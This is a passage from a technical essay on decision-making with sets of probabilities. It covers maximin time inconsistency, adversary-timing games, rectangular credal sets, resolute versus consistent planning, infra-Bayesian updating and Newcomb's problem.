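The maximin agent with a ticket on the second coin toss plans to keep it, but sells it at a low price after seeing the first toss. Grünwald and Halpern explain this time inconsistency by the timing of the adversary's choice. The credal set does not specify whether the adversary picks a distribution before or after seeing the agent's evidence.

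In their example, an agent predicts a quantity Y, which is 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. It first observes X, which is also 0 or 1, but knows nothing about how X relates to Y. It earns 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Its credal set contains every joint distribution of X and Y that gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3.

Before it sees X, the agent can plan to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be. This plan has an expected reward of 2/3 under every distribution in the set. No other plan guarantees as much, because X and Y are independent under one of the distributions, so a prediction of 0 is right only one time in three.

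Suppose the agent sees that X is 0. Under one distribution in the set, Y is always 1 when X is 0, and under another, Y is always 0. When the agent conditions every distribution on this observation, its probability that Y is 1 becomes the whole interval from 0 to 1, an extreme case of dilation. Either prediction now has a lower expectation of 0, while choosing between them with a fair coin has a lower expectation of 1/2, so the maximin agent tosses a coin. It does the same if X is 1. The agent can therefore foresee, before it sees X, that it will abandon a plan worth 2/3 for a coin toss worth 1/2.

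### Two games with the same credal set

Grünwald and Halpern describe two games that lead to these two answers. In the first, the adversary picks a distribution from the set before anyone sees X. Chance draws X from that distribution, both sides see X, and the agent makes its prediction. Chance then draws Y from the same distribution, given X.

In the second game, the agent and the adversary both see X first. The adversary then picks any distribution from the set, as long as it gives the observed value of X a positive probability. The agent predicts Y without knowing which distribution the adversary picked, and Y is then drawn from that distribution, given X. In both games, the adversary loses whatever the agent gains.

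| Agent's rule | Guaranteed if the adversary picks before X | Guaranteed if the adversary picks after X |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Always predicting 1 is an equilibrium strategy in the first game. Suppose the adversary picks the distribution that makes X and Y independent. The agent then cannot gain by changing its plan, because Y is 1 with probability 2/3 whatever X is. The adversary cannot gain by switching to another distribution, because always predicting 1 earns the agent 2/3 under every distribution the adversary can pick. If the adversary instead picked a distribution in which Y always equals X, the agent could copy X and always be right.

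In the second game, suppose X has come up 0. The adversary can pick a distribution in which X is 0 two thirds of the time. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X is 0, and is always 1 when X is 1. The probability that Y = 1 is then 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, so the distribution is in the set. The agent can earn no more than 1/2 against it. If the agent tosses a coin, no other distribution would make it earn less, provided the adversary picks without seeing how the coin lands. If X had come up 1, the adversary would have picked the same distribution with X = 0 and X = 1 swapped.

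Against this second adversary, Y is 1 only half the time, although every distribution it picks gives Y = 1 a probability of 2/3. Under each distribution, Y = 1 has probability 1/2 at one value of X and is certain at the other, which averages to 2/3. The agent never benefits from the certainty, because the adversary always picks the distribution that gives Y = 1 a probability of 1/2 at the value of X that has appeared.

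Grünwald and Halpern prove that both games have equilibria for any closed set of distributions, provided that X and Y take finitely many values and the agent has finitely many options. In any equilibrium of the first game, the agent follows a plan that is maximin before the observation. In any equilibrium of the second, it makes the maximin choice after conditioning. They conclude that there is no real inconsistency. An agent in the first game should predict 1 both before and after it sees X, and an agent in the second should intend to toss a coin from the start. The agent seems to change its mind only when we analyse one game before the observation and the other after it. Ozdenoren and Peck (2008), in *Ambiguity aversion, games against nature, and dynamic consistency*, independently reached a similar account. Hill (2020) also finds that a standard argument about inconsistency tacitly assumes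 that choosing between two bets in advance is the same as choosing between plans for when the information arrives.

This explains the paradox but leaves a practical problem. An agent that conditions its whole set and then applies the maximin rule tosses a coin in either game, because the conditioned set is the same in both. To earn 2/3 in the first game, it needs a way to keep to its earlier plan. Seidenfeld saw the gap between the two answers as a problem for the worst-case approach itself. Grünwald and Halpern disagreed in an earlier paper, *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2004), which recommended either ignoring the evidence or following the plan that was best beforehand.

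The first game seems the better model for many agents that face no real adversary. If one fixed process generates both X and Y, their joint distribution does not change when X appears.

The gap between the games can be much larger than 1/6. Grünwald and Halpern give an example with a set built from two distributions. In a version with round numbers, X is 0 with probability 0.99 under the first distribution and 1 with probability 0.99 under the second. Under both, Y is 1 with probability 0.99 when X takes its more likely value and with probability 0.01 otherwise. Always predicting 1 earns 0.98 under either distribution. But after the agent sees X = 0, the probability that Y is 1 could be 0.99 or 0.01, so the maximin choice is again a coin toss.

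If the adversary picks a distribution before X is drawn, X = 0 is strong evidence that it picked the first one, which makes that value 99 times as likely as the other does. Conditioning each distribution separately discards this evidence. If the adversary picks after seeing X, there is no such evidence to discard.

### Rectangular sets

The two answers agree if the credal set is rectangular, which means that it contains its whole hull. The hull consists of every distribution that can be formed by taking the probabilities of X from one member of the set, the probabilities of Y given X = 0 from another, and those given X = 1 from a third.

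For example, suppose X is a fair coin and Y is independent of it, with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3 of being 1. In every distribution in this set, the probability that Y = 1 is the same after either value of X. The set's rectangular hull also contains a distribution in which that probability is 1/3 after X = 0 and 2/3 after X = 1, so the set is not rectangular.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular, any plan that is maximin after each observation is also maximin beforehand, whatever the rewards. This holds because the adversary can combine the worst probabilities given each value of X in a single distribution. A plan's lower expectation is then an average of its lower expectations after each value of X, with the weights that make this average smallest, so improving the worst case after any observation never makes the plan worse overall.

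The converse does not always hold, because a plan can be maximin beforehand and still contain a poor choice for an observation that may never occur. Suppose an agent must predict Y, which has three possible values. They are equally likely when X is 0, and have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 when X is 1. The probability that X is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If it is 0, every plan is right with probability 1/3, so no plan can guarantee more than that. A plan that predicts the second value when X is 1 does guarantee 1/3, so it is maximin, but once the agent observes that X is 1, predicting the first value is better. This cannot happen if the set of distributions is rectangular and every distribution in it gives every observation a positive probability.

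Rectangularity is not necessary either. If X is a fair coin, Y is independent of X in every distribution in the set, and the probability that Y is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1, then the set is not rectangular. But the maximin choice after seeing X is still maximin beforehand, because seeing X gives the agent no information about Y.

Economists have studied a related requirement, dynamic consistency, which applies to an agent's whole ranking of plans, not just its favourite. An agent that prefers one plan to another after every possible observation must also prefer that plan beforehand. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) considers agents that satisfy versions of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage and regard every observation as possible. It proves that such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it conditions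 every prior in the set. This theorem covers any finite number of stages, while Grünwald and Halpern's covers a single observation.

A problem can satisfy one kind of consistency without the other. If the agent in the prediction problem could also take a sure payment of 2, it would take the payment before and after seeing X. But before seeing X, it would still rank always predicting 1 above tossing a coin, and after seeing X, it would reverse that ranking.

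### What consistency costs

Any credal set can be made rectangular by replacing it with its hull, but the hull may leave out what the agent knew. In the prediction problem, X can have any distribution, and Y can have any distribution given either value of X. The hull therefore contains every joint distribution of X and Y, including one in which Y is never 1. An agent that uses the hull tosses a coin both before and after seeing X. It is consistent, but it no longer uses the fact that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, so its guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In effect, it treats every adversary as one that picks after seeing X.

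Epstein and Schneider describe a similar drawback with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red, between 15 and 45 are blue, and the rest are green. One bet pays 1 unless the ball is red, so its expected reward is exactly 2/3. Another pays 1 unless the ball is blue, so its expected reward could be as low as 1/2. The agent prefers the first bet. Someone then draws a ball and announces whether it is green. If it is green, both bets pay. If it is not, the first bet pays only if the ball is blue, which has a probability as low as 1/3, and the second pays only if it is red, which has a probability as low as 0.4. The agent now prefers the second bet.

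Replacing the set with its hull removes the reversal. But the hull allows the probability of red to be anything from 0.2 to 0.56, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The first bet's lower expectation falls to 0.44 and the second's stays at 0.5, so the agent prefers the second from the start. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in cases like this.

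They think it natural when an agent's knowledge consists of separate beliefs about each next step. Suppose a quantity goes up or down by 1 in each period, and the agent knows only that the probability of a rise lies in the same interval every time, whatever happened before. This knowledge doesn't link the probabilities in different periods, so allowing every combination of them discards none of it. For other cases, they distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the larger set that it uses to choose. The agent can then still believe that a third of the balls are red while choosing as if the proportion might be different.

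Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns facts. An earlier section combined every attack probability from 0.09 to 0.19 with every detection probability from 0.2 to 0.8. That set is rectangular for someone who learns whether there is an attack before learning whether the alarm sounds, but the agent learns these facts in the opposite order. The rectangular hull for the agent's order combines the highest chance of an attack after an alarm with the highest chance after silence, even though no single detection probability gives both. The hull therefore allows an overall attack probability of up to 0.28, above the designer's limit of 0.19.

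### When to ignore evidence

The best plan in the prediction problem ignores X. Grünwald and Halpern give a general condition under which some maximin plan ignores the evidence. The condition is that for every distribution of Y the set allows, the set also contains a joint distribution with the same probabilities for Y in which X and Y are independent. The adversary can then make X useless, so no plan that uses X can guarantee more than the best plan that ignores it.

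Their 2004 paper gives the example of a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. The doctor knows that tuberculosis may be more common in some districts but has no idea which. Many doctors would disregard the address, and the condition justifies doing so. It doesn't if the doctor has figures for the patient's district, because the set of distributions then excludes those that make the address irrelevant.

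Ignoring X also makes the agent's expectations accurate. In the prediction problem, the agent expects to be right two thirds of the time, and it will be, whatever the relation between X and Y. If it instead conditions its set of distributions on X, it reports after every observation that the probability that Y is 1 could be anything, although Y is 1 in two thirds of all cases. Grünwald and Halpern therefore say that conditioning is not calibrated here. They prove that for convex sets, any update rule that is calibrated and as precise as possible amounts to conditioning on all of the evidence, part of it, or none of it.

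All this assumes that the reward depends only on Y and the prediction. Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.6, and a wrong prediction loses 1 if Y equals X and 2 if it does not. Always predicting 1 now has a worst-case expected reward of −0.8, because X might be 1 whenever Y is 0. The agent does better by predicting the opposite of X with probability 2/3 and the same as X with probability 1/3, which gives an expected reward of about −0.67 under every distribution. This rule is also the maximin choice after the agent sees X, so there is no time inconsistency.

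### When neither ignoring nor conditioning works

Sometimes the best plan uses the evidence, but conditioning the set does not produce that plan. Grünwald and Halpern show this with a version of the Monty Hall problem, which has the same structure as the three prisoners puzzle. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, like the guard, rules out door 2 or door 3 by opening it. The contestant may then switch to the other closed door. The car is worth 1, and switching costs a little, say 0.1.

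Switching no matter which door the host opens wins the car two times in three, so it earns 0.57 on average after the penalty for switching. No other plan guarantees as much. A contestant who ignores the host considers every door equally likely and stays with door 1 to avoid the penalty, for an expected reward of 0.33.

A contestant who conditions the set gives door 1 the same interval that prisoner A had, from 0 to 1/2. Staying might then earn nothing, while switching earns at least 0.4. Tossing a fair coin between them guarantees 0.45, which is the maximin choice. (Grünwald and Halpern's formula charges only for switches that fail, which makes the probability of switching slightly less than one half but leads to the same conclusion.)

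Conditioning fails because its worst cases together require a host who cannot exist. After door 2 opens, the worst case for switching is a host who always opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1. After door 3 opens, it is a host who always opens door 3 in the same situation. No host can do both, but an adversary who chose the host's habits after seeing which door opened could produce either worst case. Ignoring the host fails because an open door rules out one location for the car, so the host's choice can never be independent of where the car is.

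### Questions about a real opponent

A designer can first ask whether the opponent sees the agent's evidence before acting. An attacker who commits to a method weeks in advance is playing something like the first game, while one who can read the network's alarm log and then decide what to do that night is closer to the second. Seeing the evidence matters only if the opponent can still change its plans in response.

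It is also important to know what keeps a trusted figure from changing. Even if the attacker sends the network agent its odd and even numbers, the agent can safely ignore them as long as attacks stay at 5 per cent of days overall. The attacker might be held to that rate if it has the resources for only one attack every twenty days. But if 5 per cent is just an average from past records, the attacker may be able to attack on 10 per cent of days, whichever kind of number it sends, and staying connected then loses on average.

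In longer problems, the designer needs to know when the adversary's choices become fixed. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone. A dented blade makes it drift with an unknown but constant probability. Wind also pushes it off course, with probabilities that keep changing. A city testing sites for monitors in its no-fly zones can change the drone's chance of detection until it settles on the monitors' positions. In a small abstract problem, the agent can guarantee a value of 66⅔ if the adversary must fix its probabilities at the start, but only 65½ if the adversary can change them along the way. Earlier work had found no such difference for agents that see the whole state of their environment, provided the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately.

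An adversary that sees the agent's action has a further advantage. In another problem from Bovy and colleagues, one action does well when a certain probability is high and the other does well when it is low. An adversary that sees the action first sets the probability to 0.1 against the first action or 0.9 against the second, which limits the agent to 30. If the adversary must move first, the agent can earn 150 by choosing between the actions at random.

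Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent becomes overcautious if it prepares for an unrealistically strong adversary, while too weak an adversary misses changes that the agent will meet. For stock control, they think it more natural to assume that the adversary cannot react to the action the agent has just taken. They add that an adversary that remembers the past can be worth modelling even where no opponent exists, because it can represent hidden variables that make the environment's behaviour depend on its history.

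The opponent may also set the rewards. If it first learns what the agent has observed, it can penalize mistakes most heavily where the evidence is most misleading. Grünwald and Halpern's 2004 paper mentions an even stronger adversary, which decides after the observation whether to let the agent play at all. A bookmaker who offers bets only on certain days has this power, so an average over all days may be a poor guide to the days on which the agent can bet.

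Sometimes a designer cannot find out which game the agent is in. In the original prediction problem, always predicting 1 guarantees 2/3 if the adversary picks before X and nothing if it picks after, while tossing a coin guarantees 1/2 in both cases. Always predicting 1 has the higher average guarantee if the probability that the adversary picks after X is below 1/4. A designer who has no basis for estimating that probability can guarantee 1/2 only by having the agent toss the coin.

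## Keeping the agent to its plan

An agent can miss a sure gain through bad planning even when it observes nothing along the way. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, shows this with two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. Someone offers the agent A and then, right after it answers, B. The agent knows both offers are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H in between. Accepting both bets earns 5 whether or not H is true, so refusing both is a mistake whatever the agent believes.

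An agent with a single prior never makes this mistake. If H has probability p, A is worth 15 − 25p and B is worth 25p − 10. A is favourable when p is below 0.6 and B when p is above 0.4, so the agent always wants at least one of them. If the agent instead has a credal set in which p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, A is worth anything from −5 to 12.5 and B anything from −7.5 to 10, so a maximin agent that considers each bet in isolation refuses both. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have a single prior.

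### Looking ahead

Elga originally included maximin in his list of faulty rules, but he removed it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) after correspondence with Teddy Seidenfeld, because a maximin agent that thinks ahead accepts both bets. Mahtani sets out the calculation in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (2016).

| Answer to A | Lower expectation if it accepts B | Lower expectation if it refuses B |
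|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5 | −5 |
| Refused | −7.5 | 0 |

The agent can foresee that it will accept B if it has accepted A, and refuse B if it has refused A. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the agent accepts A.

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* proves that this works for any interval, as long as the agent is certain that it will follow the rule later, that its beliefs about H will stay the same, and that it will remember its first answer. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance fail even under these conditions, because they permit either answer to B and so the agent cannot work out which it will give. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse B, whatever it does about A. If p is 0.8, accepting A is worth 0 and refusing it is worth 5, so E-admissibility permits refusing A. When B arrives, refusing it is best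 if p is 0.1, so E-admissibility permits that too. The agent may therefore refuse both bets, even though no distribution in the set makes refusing both the best plan.

Isaac Levi knew about cases like this and accepted them. According to Elga, Levi thought that a rational agent need not use the same distribution in two different decisions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about rationality. In their view, an agent should make the best decision it can at each moment, and a rule that compares whole sequences afterwards does not help it do so. This objection is fair for losses that nobody could have foreseen, but Elga's agent knows about both bets from the start and can foresee the loss.

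Mahtani objects that looking ahead requires agents to predict their own choices, and that people with imprecise probabilities cannot do this. Someone whose probability for rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8 might buy a ticket on rain at 0.45 on one occasion and refuse it on another, with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares this to the way a person's guess about whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets might vary between occasions. The objection has less force against a machine that runs the maximin rule as a fixed program, because the machine can compute its later choice. It still applies to a machine that uses a permissive rule and picks arbitrarily among the permitted options.

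Looking ahead can also lead a maximin agent to pay to avoid information, a drawback Elga mentions in his errata. The owner of the ticket on the second coin toss would do this. The problem does not arise with Elga's two bets, because the agent observes nothing between them. When evidence does arrive, the agent needs another way to handle the conflict between its plan and its later choices.

### Following a policy chosen in advance

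The simplest remedy is to choose a whole policy at the start and carry it out. At the planning stage, the permissive rules (E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance) all exclude refusing both bets, because accepting both earns 5 under every distribution and refusing both earns 0. However, an agent that plans to refuse A and accept B could reconsider after refusing A, and these rules would again permit it to refuse B. The agent therefore has to treat its plan as binding, which philosophers call resolute choice.

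Elga argues that rationality cannot require an agent to keep to its plan. Suppose Sally, who cares only about money, has refused A and must now decide whether to accept B. In another situation, she is only ever offered B. Accepting B has the same monetary consequences in both situations, and her beliefs about H are the same. Elga concludes that she cannot be obliged to accept B in one situation and free to refuse it in the other. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, a rule against breaking them is arbitrary.

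Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply that people who keep to their plans do better in some circumstances. This doesn't give Sally a new reason when she considers B, so it may not satisfy Elga. It matters more to a designer, who is choosing a program for the whole sequence rather than a single act at the end. A program that keeps to a plan of accepting both bets earns at least 5, while one that reconsiders may earn nothing.

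The practical difficulties are greater than the philosophical one. Suppose an agent sees n yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two actions. It has 4 possible deterministic policies when n is 1, but more than 4 billion when n is 5. A policy chosen in advance also gives no guidance about events the agent did not foresee.

### Planning around later choices

An agent that cannot bind itself to a plan can still take its future behaviour into account. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) studies this approach, which the economist Robert Strotz introduced as consistent planning. The agent works backwards from its last decision, predicts what it will do at each point, and chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow.

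In Siniscalchi's example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. The agent can take a safe option or a bet, both of which pay 1 if the ball is green. If the ball is not green, the safe option pays 1/2. Under the bet, the agent learns that the ball is not green, must then name amber or blue, and wins 1 if it is right.

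The best plan is to take the bet and name blue. This wins on blue and green, so its expected reward is exactly 2/3. But once the agent learns that the ball is not green, the probability of amber is at least 1/3, while the probability of blue could be 0. A maximin agent then names amber. The lower expectation of betting and naming amber is only 1/3, because there may be no green balls, while the safe option's is 1/2. A consistent planner foresees that it would name amber, so it takes the safe option.

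Consistent planning avoids the worst result, but it guarantees the agent only 1/2, while a resolute agent gets the best guarantee, 2/3. The same is true in the prediction problem of the previous section, where Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and the agent knows nothing about how X relates to Y. A consistent planner foresees that it will toss a coin after seeing X, which guarantees 1/2. It would give up as much as 1/6 to avoid seeing X, because it would then predict 1 and be right with probability 2/3.

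Siniscalchi shows that the agent's preferences between decision problems reveal its foresight. Economists therefore don't need to describe such a planner as several selves playing a game against one another, as they often have. In the urn example, the agent prefers a bet that lets it name only blue to one that lets it name only amber, but it is indifferent between the amber-only bet and one that lets it name either colour. Together, these preferences show that it expects to name amber whenever it can.

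### Making the update depend on the plan

*Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021) states that, in general, an ambiguity-averse agent must relax either dynamic consistency or consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. A rectangular set avoids this dilemma, but only by restricting what the agent can believe. Consistent planning keeps consequentialism and lets the agent's preferences change, while resolute choice keeps dynamic consistency and relaxes consequentialism.

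In *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors*, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff (2007) also give up consequentialism, but they do it by changing how the agent updates. After an observation, their agent conditions only some of its priors. It selects these based on the observation, the available options and the plan it chose beforehand, so that the plan is still the maximin choice.

In the prediction problem, the plan is to predict 1 whatever X is. After the agent sees X = 0, predicting 1 is still its maximin choice only if every prior it keeps gives Y = 1 a probability of at least 1/2. If it keeps as many priors as this condition allows, its probability interval for Y = 1 becomes 1/2 to 1. If it had conditioned all the priors, the interval would have been 0 to 1 and it would have tossed a coin.

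Now suppose that a correct prediction of 0 earns 3 instead of 1. Always predicting 0 then guarantees an expected reward of 1, so it becomes the plan. To keep to this plan after seeing X = 0, the agent must drop every prior that gives Y = 1 a probability above 3/4, which leaves an interval of 0 to 0.75. The agent reports different probabilities in the two cases because the rewards differ, even though the evidence is the same.

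### The critique by Al-Najjar and Weinstein

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature: A Critical Assessment* (2009), Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists consider irrational. An agent that plans around its later choices may refuse free information. An agent that sticks to its plan lets its decisions depend on rewards it can no longer receive, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare to worrying about sunk costs. They also argue that the sets of priors in theories of ambiguity aversion are not beliefs in the usual sense, because the theories have no satisfactory account of how to update them.

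Siniscalchi's analysis answers the objection about information by explaining the behaviour. A consistent planner avoids information only because it dislikes the decision it will make after learning it. The ticket's owner would happily watch the first toss if someone first removed the option to sell. But an agent that can't remove the option will still pay to avoid the information.

The comparison with sunk costs is weaker than it looks. A sunk cost is the same whatever turns out to be true, so ignoring it cannot change which option is best. In the prediction problem, what the agent would have earned after X = 1 depends on the distribution. Because Y is 1 two thirds of the time overall, a distribution that makes predicting 1 fail after X = 0 must make it succeed more often after X = 1. An agent that ignores this guards against one worst case after X = 0 and another after X = 1, although no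 single distribution allows both. The agent therefore has good reason to count the other branch, provided that the adversary had to choose a distribution before X appeared.

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler replied to the more general charge of irrationality by arguing that when an agent has no information on which to base a prior, admitting this can be more rational than choosing an arbitrary prior to satisfy the standard axioms. Their argument supports using a set of priors but doesn't cover how to update the set.

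The complaint about beliefs is hardest to answer when an update discards priors to protect a plan. Elga makes a similar objection to a proposal in which an agent's actions narrow its probabilities. Under that proposal, an agent that refuses bet A narrows its interval for H from 0.1–0.8 to 0.6–0.8, and so accepts B. By the same reasoning, someone would become confident of rain by putting on a rain poncho, or of dry weather by choosing a suede jacket. A better update would keep what the agent has learned about the world separate from what it needs to remember about its plan.

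### Scaled distributions with offsets

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, has an update of this kind. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Each element of the agent's set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, and the scale λ and offset b are each 0 or more. The pair's value is λ times the expected reward under μ, plus b. The agent ranks its options by the lowest value that any pair gives them. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

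When the agent makes an observation, it updates every pair in three steps.

1. It removes the histories that the observation ruled out and leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. They now add up to less than 1, unless the pair had made the observation certain.
2. It adds to the offset the reward that the pair expected on the removed histories if the agent followed its plan there.
3. It rescales the whole set. It subtracts one amount from every offset and multiplies every pair by one factor, so that a reward of 0 on all remaining histories has a lowest value of 0, and a reward of 1 on all of them has a lowest value of 1.

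Rescaling treats all pairs alike, so it doesn't affect which option is best. The first two steps do the important work.

In the prediction problem, every distribution in the credal set is a mixture of four extreme ones. Suppose the agent plans to predict 1 and then sees X = 0. The table shows the four pairs before rescaling and the value of each of the agent's options under each pair.

| How X relates to Y | Scale | Offset | Predict 1 | Toss a coin | Predict 0 |
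|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is always 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| X is 0 exactly when Y is 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| X is 0 exactly when Y is 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
| X is always 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Lowest value | | | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Predicting 1 has the highest worst-case value, so the agent keeps to its plan. In the third row, X is 0 exactly when Y is 0, so predicting 1 is certain to be wrong now that X = 0 has appeared. Conditioning alone would therefore make this distribution the worst case for predicting 1. But under the same distribution, the plan would always have been right after X = 1, which had a probability of 2/3. The offset includes that 2/3, so the distribution no longer counts against the plan.

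The fourth distribution gave X = 0 no chance, so the generalised Bayes rule cannot condition it on that event. Here its scale falls to 0, so it gives every option the same value.

Rescaling multiplies the bottom row by 3/2, which gives 1, 1/2 and 0. The 1 means that even a sure reward of 1 after X = 0 would not raise the guarantee of the whole plan above 2/3. It does not mean that the prediction is certain to be right.

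If the set contains only one distribution, the update reduces to ordinary conditioning. Suppose X is a fair coin and independent of Y. After X = 0 the scale is 1/2 and the offset is 1/3, so predicting Y = 1 is worth 2/3 and predicting Y = 0 is worth 1/2. Subtracting the offset and dividing by the scale gives 2/3 and 1/3, the usual conditional probabilities. The offset doesn't affect the choice here because it adds the same amount to every option, but when the set contains several distributions, it can change which one is the worst case.

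The scale preserves evidence about which distribution is true. The earlier set was built from two distributions, which give X = 0 probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 respectively. Under both, Y is 1 with probability 0.99 when X takes its more likely value and 0.01 otherwise. After X = 0, the second distribution has a scale of only 0.01, so the agent's choice can change the value under that distribution by at most 0.01. With the offsets included, the lowest value across the two distributions is 0.98 for predicting 1, about 0.50 for tossing a coin, and 0.01 for predicting 0.

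Scaling without the offsets would give worse results than conditioning. Every option would be worth less than 0.01 under the second distribution, because that distribution made X = 0 so unlikely. The second distribution would then become the worst case for predicting 1, and the agent would predict 0, which is wrong 98 per cent of the time under either distribution if the agent does the same after X = 1. The offset adds the 0.98 that the plan would have earned after X = 1 to each option's value under the second distribution.

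The same update protects the owner of the coin-toss ticket. Suppose the first toss lands heads and the plan was to keep the ticket. Keeping it is worth 0.5 under every distribution, counting what it would have been worth after tails. Selling it for 0.1 could be worth as little as 0.05, so the owner refuses the offer and has no reason to pay to avoid looking.

### What the update needs to know

The offset depends on the reward function, which must cover complete histories, including those that the observation has ruled out. If the designer changes the rewards after an update, the agent cannot correct its offsets from the pairs alone, because it has already discarded the probabilities it used to calculate them. It would have to return to the original set and redo the update.

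The offset also depends on what the agent would have done on the other branch. In the prediction problem, the plan for X = 1 determines what is best after X = 0. These are the lowest values before rescaling.

| Plan for X = 1 | Predict 1 after X = 0 | Toss a coin after X = 0 | Predict 0 after X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Predict 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

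In each row, the best choice after X = 0 is to do whatever the agent planned to do after X = 1. An agent that had planned to predict 0 would therefore still predict 0, although always predicting 0 guarantees only 1/3. After the update, the agent has no reason to abandon the best policy if it already follows it, but it can also stay with a bad one, so it still has to compare complete policies at some point to find the best.

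The infra-Bayesian update is therefore closely related to choosing a policy in advance. Before rescaling, the lowest value of an option equals the guarantee the whole policy would have had if the agent had always intended to take that option at this point. An agent that has already found the best policy will make the same choices whether it updates or just follows that policy. The update is more useful when the agent has only a rough plan, because the agent can work out the details after it sees what happens, and any improvement it finds also improves the original guarantee.

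It also saves memory, because the agent stores one number for each pair instead of everything it knew about a branch that did not occur. Aryal and colleagues point out that the agent needs to store only the extreme pairs, like the four in the prediction problem, and that updating never creates new ones.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about beliefs is weaker here. Before rescaling, the scaled distributions depend only on the original set and the observation. The rewards and the plan affect only the offsets, so someone who wants to know what the agent has learned about Y can ignore the offsets. But Elga's objection remains. Two agents with the same scaled distributions can act differently because of what each would have done on a branch that never happened. In counterfactual mugging, a problem about a predictor, that dependence costs the agent money.

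The update also assumes that the adversary chose its distribution before the observation. If the adversary can choose after seeing X, the offset includes rewards that the adversary never had to allow. The agent then keeps predicting 1, even though tossing a coin has a better guarantee.

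## Representing a predictor

An ordinary credal set was enough for Omega's two questions because Omega wanted the bettor to lose, and so does the adversary who picks a distribution from the set. A predictor that may also reward some policies needs a different representation.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1970. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone or both boxes. A predictor called Omega has already predicted the choice, and it put the million in B only if it predicted that the agent would take B alone.

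Philosophers disagree about the right choice because they disagree about what makes an option good. Kment writes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that evidential decision theory judges an option by its evidential connections to possible outcomes, while causal decision theory judges it by the causal connections the agent believes in. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* traces the split to a requirement that the possible states of the world be independent of the agent's acts. Whether B is full is causally independent of the choice, because Omega has already filled it or left it empty. But it isn't probabilistically independent, because taking B alone is strong evidence that B is full.

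Let p be the probability that B is full. If the choice cannot affect p, taking B alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so a causal decision theorist takes both. An evidential decision theorist uses a different p for each choice. If Omega is right with probability q, taking B alone is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − q), so an evidential decision theorist takes B alone if q exceeds 0.5005.

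The dispute is still open. Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory, that examples by the philosopher Arif Ahmed support evidential decision theory, and that a new account must cover both. A designer who writes the agent's program before Omega makes its prediction has an easier decision, because the program affects what Omega puts in box B. A program that takes only box B earns $1,000,000, and one that takes both boxes earns $1,000. From here on, "the best policy" means the policy with the best expected result when Omega predicts it correctly, or as accurately as the problem allows.

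### A fixed set and a set that depends on the policy

Suppose a maximin agent knows nothing about the contents of B, so its credal set contains every p from 0 to 1. The lower expectation is $0 for taking B alone and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both. More information about the box doesn't change this choice, because the lower expectation of taking both is $1,000 higher for any fixed credal set. For example, if the agent knew that p was at least 0.9, the lower expectations would be $900,000 and $901,000.

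Judging both policies against the same set of distributions is the mistake. A designer can instead give each policy its own set. The set for "take B alone" contains only the distribution in which B is full, and the set for "take both" contains only the one in which B is empty. The lower expectation is then $1,000,000 for taking B alone and $1,000 for taking both.

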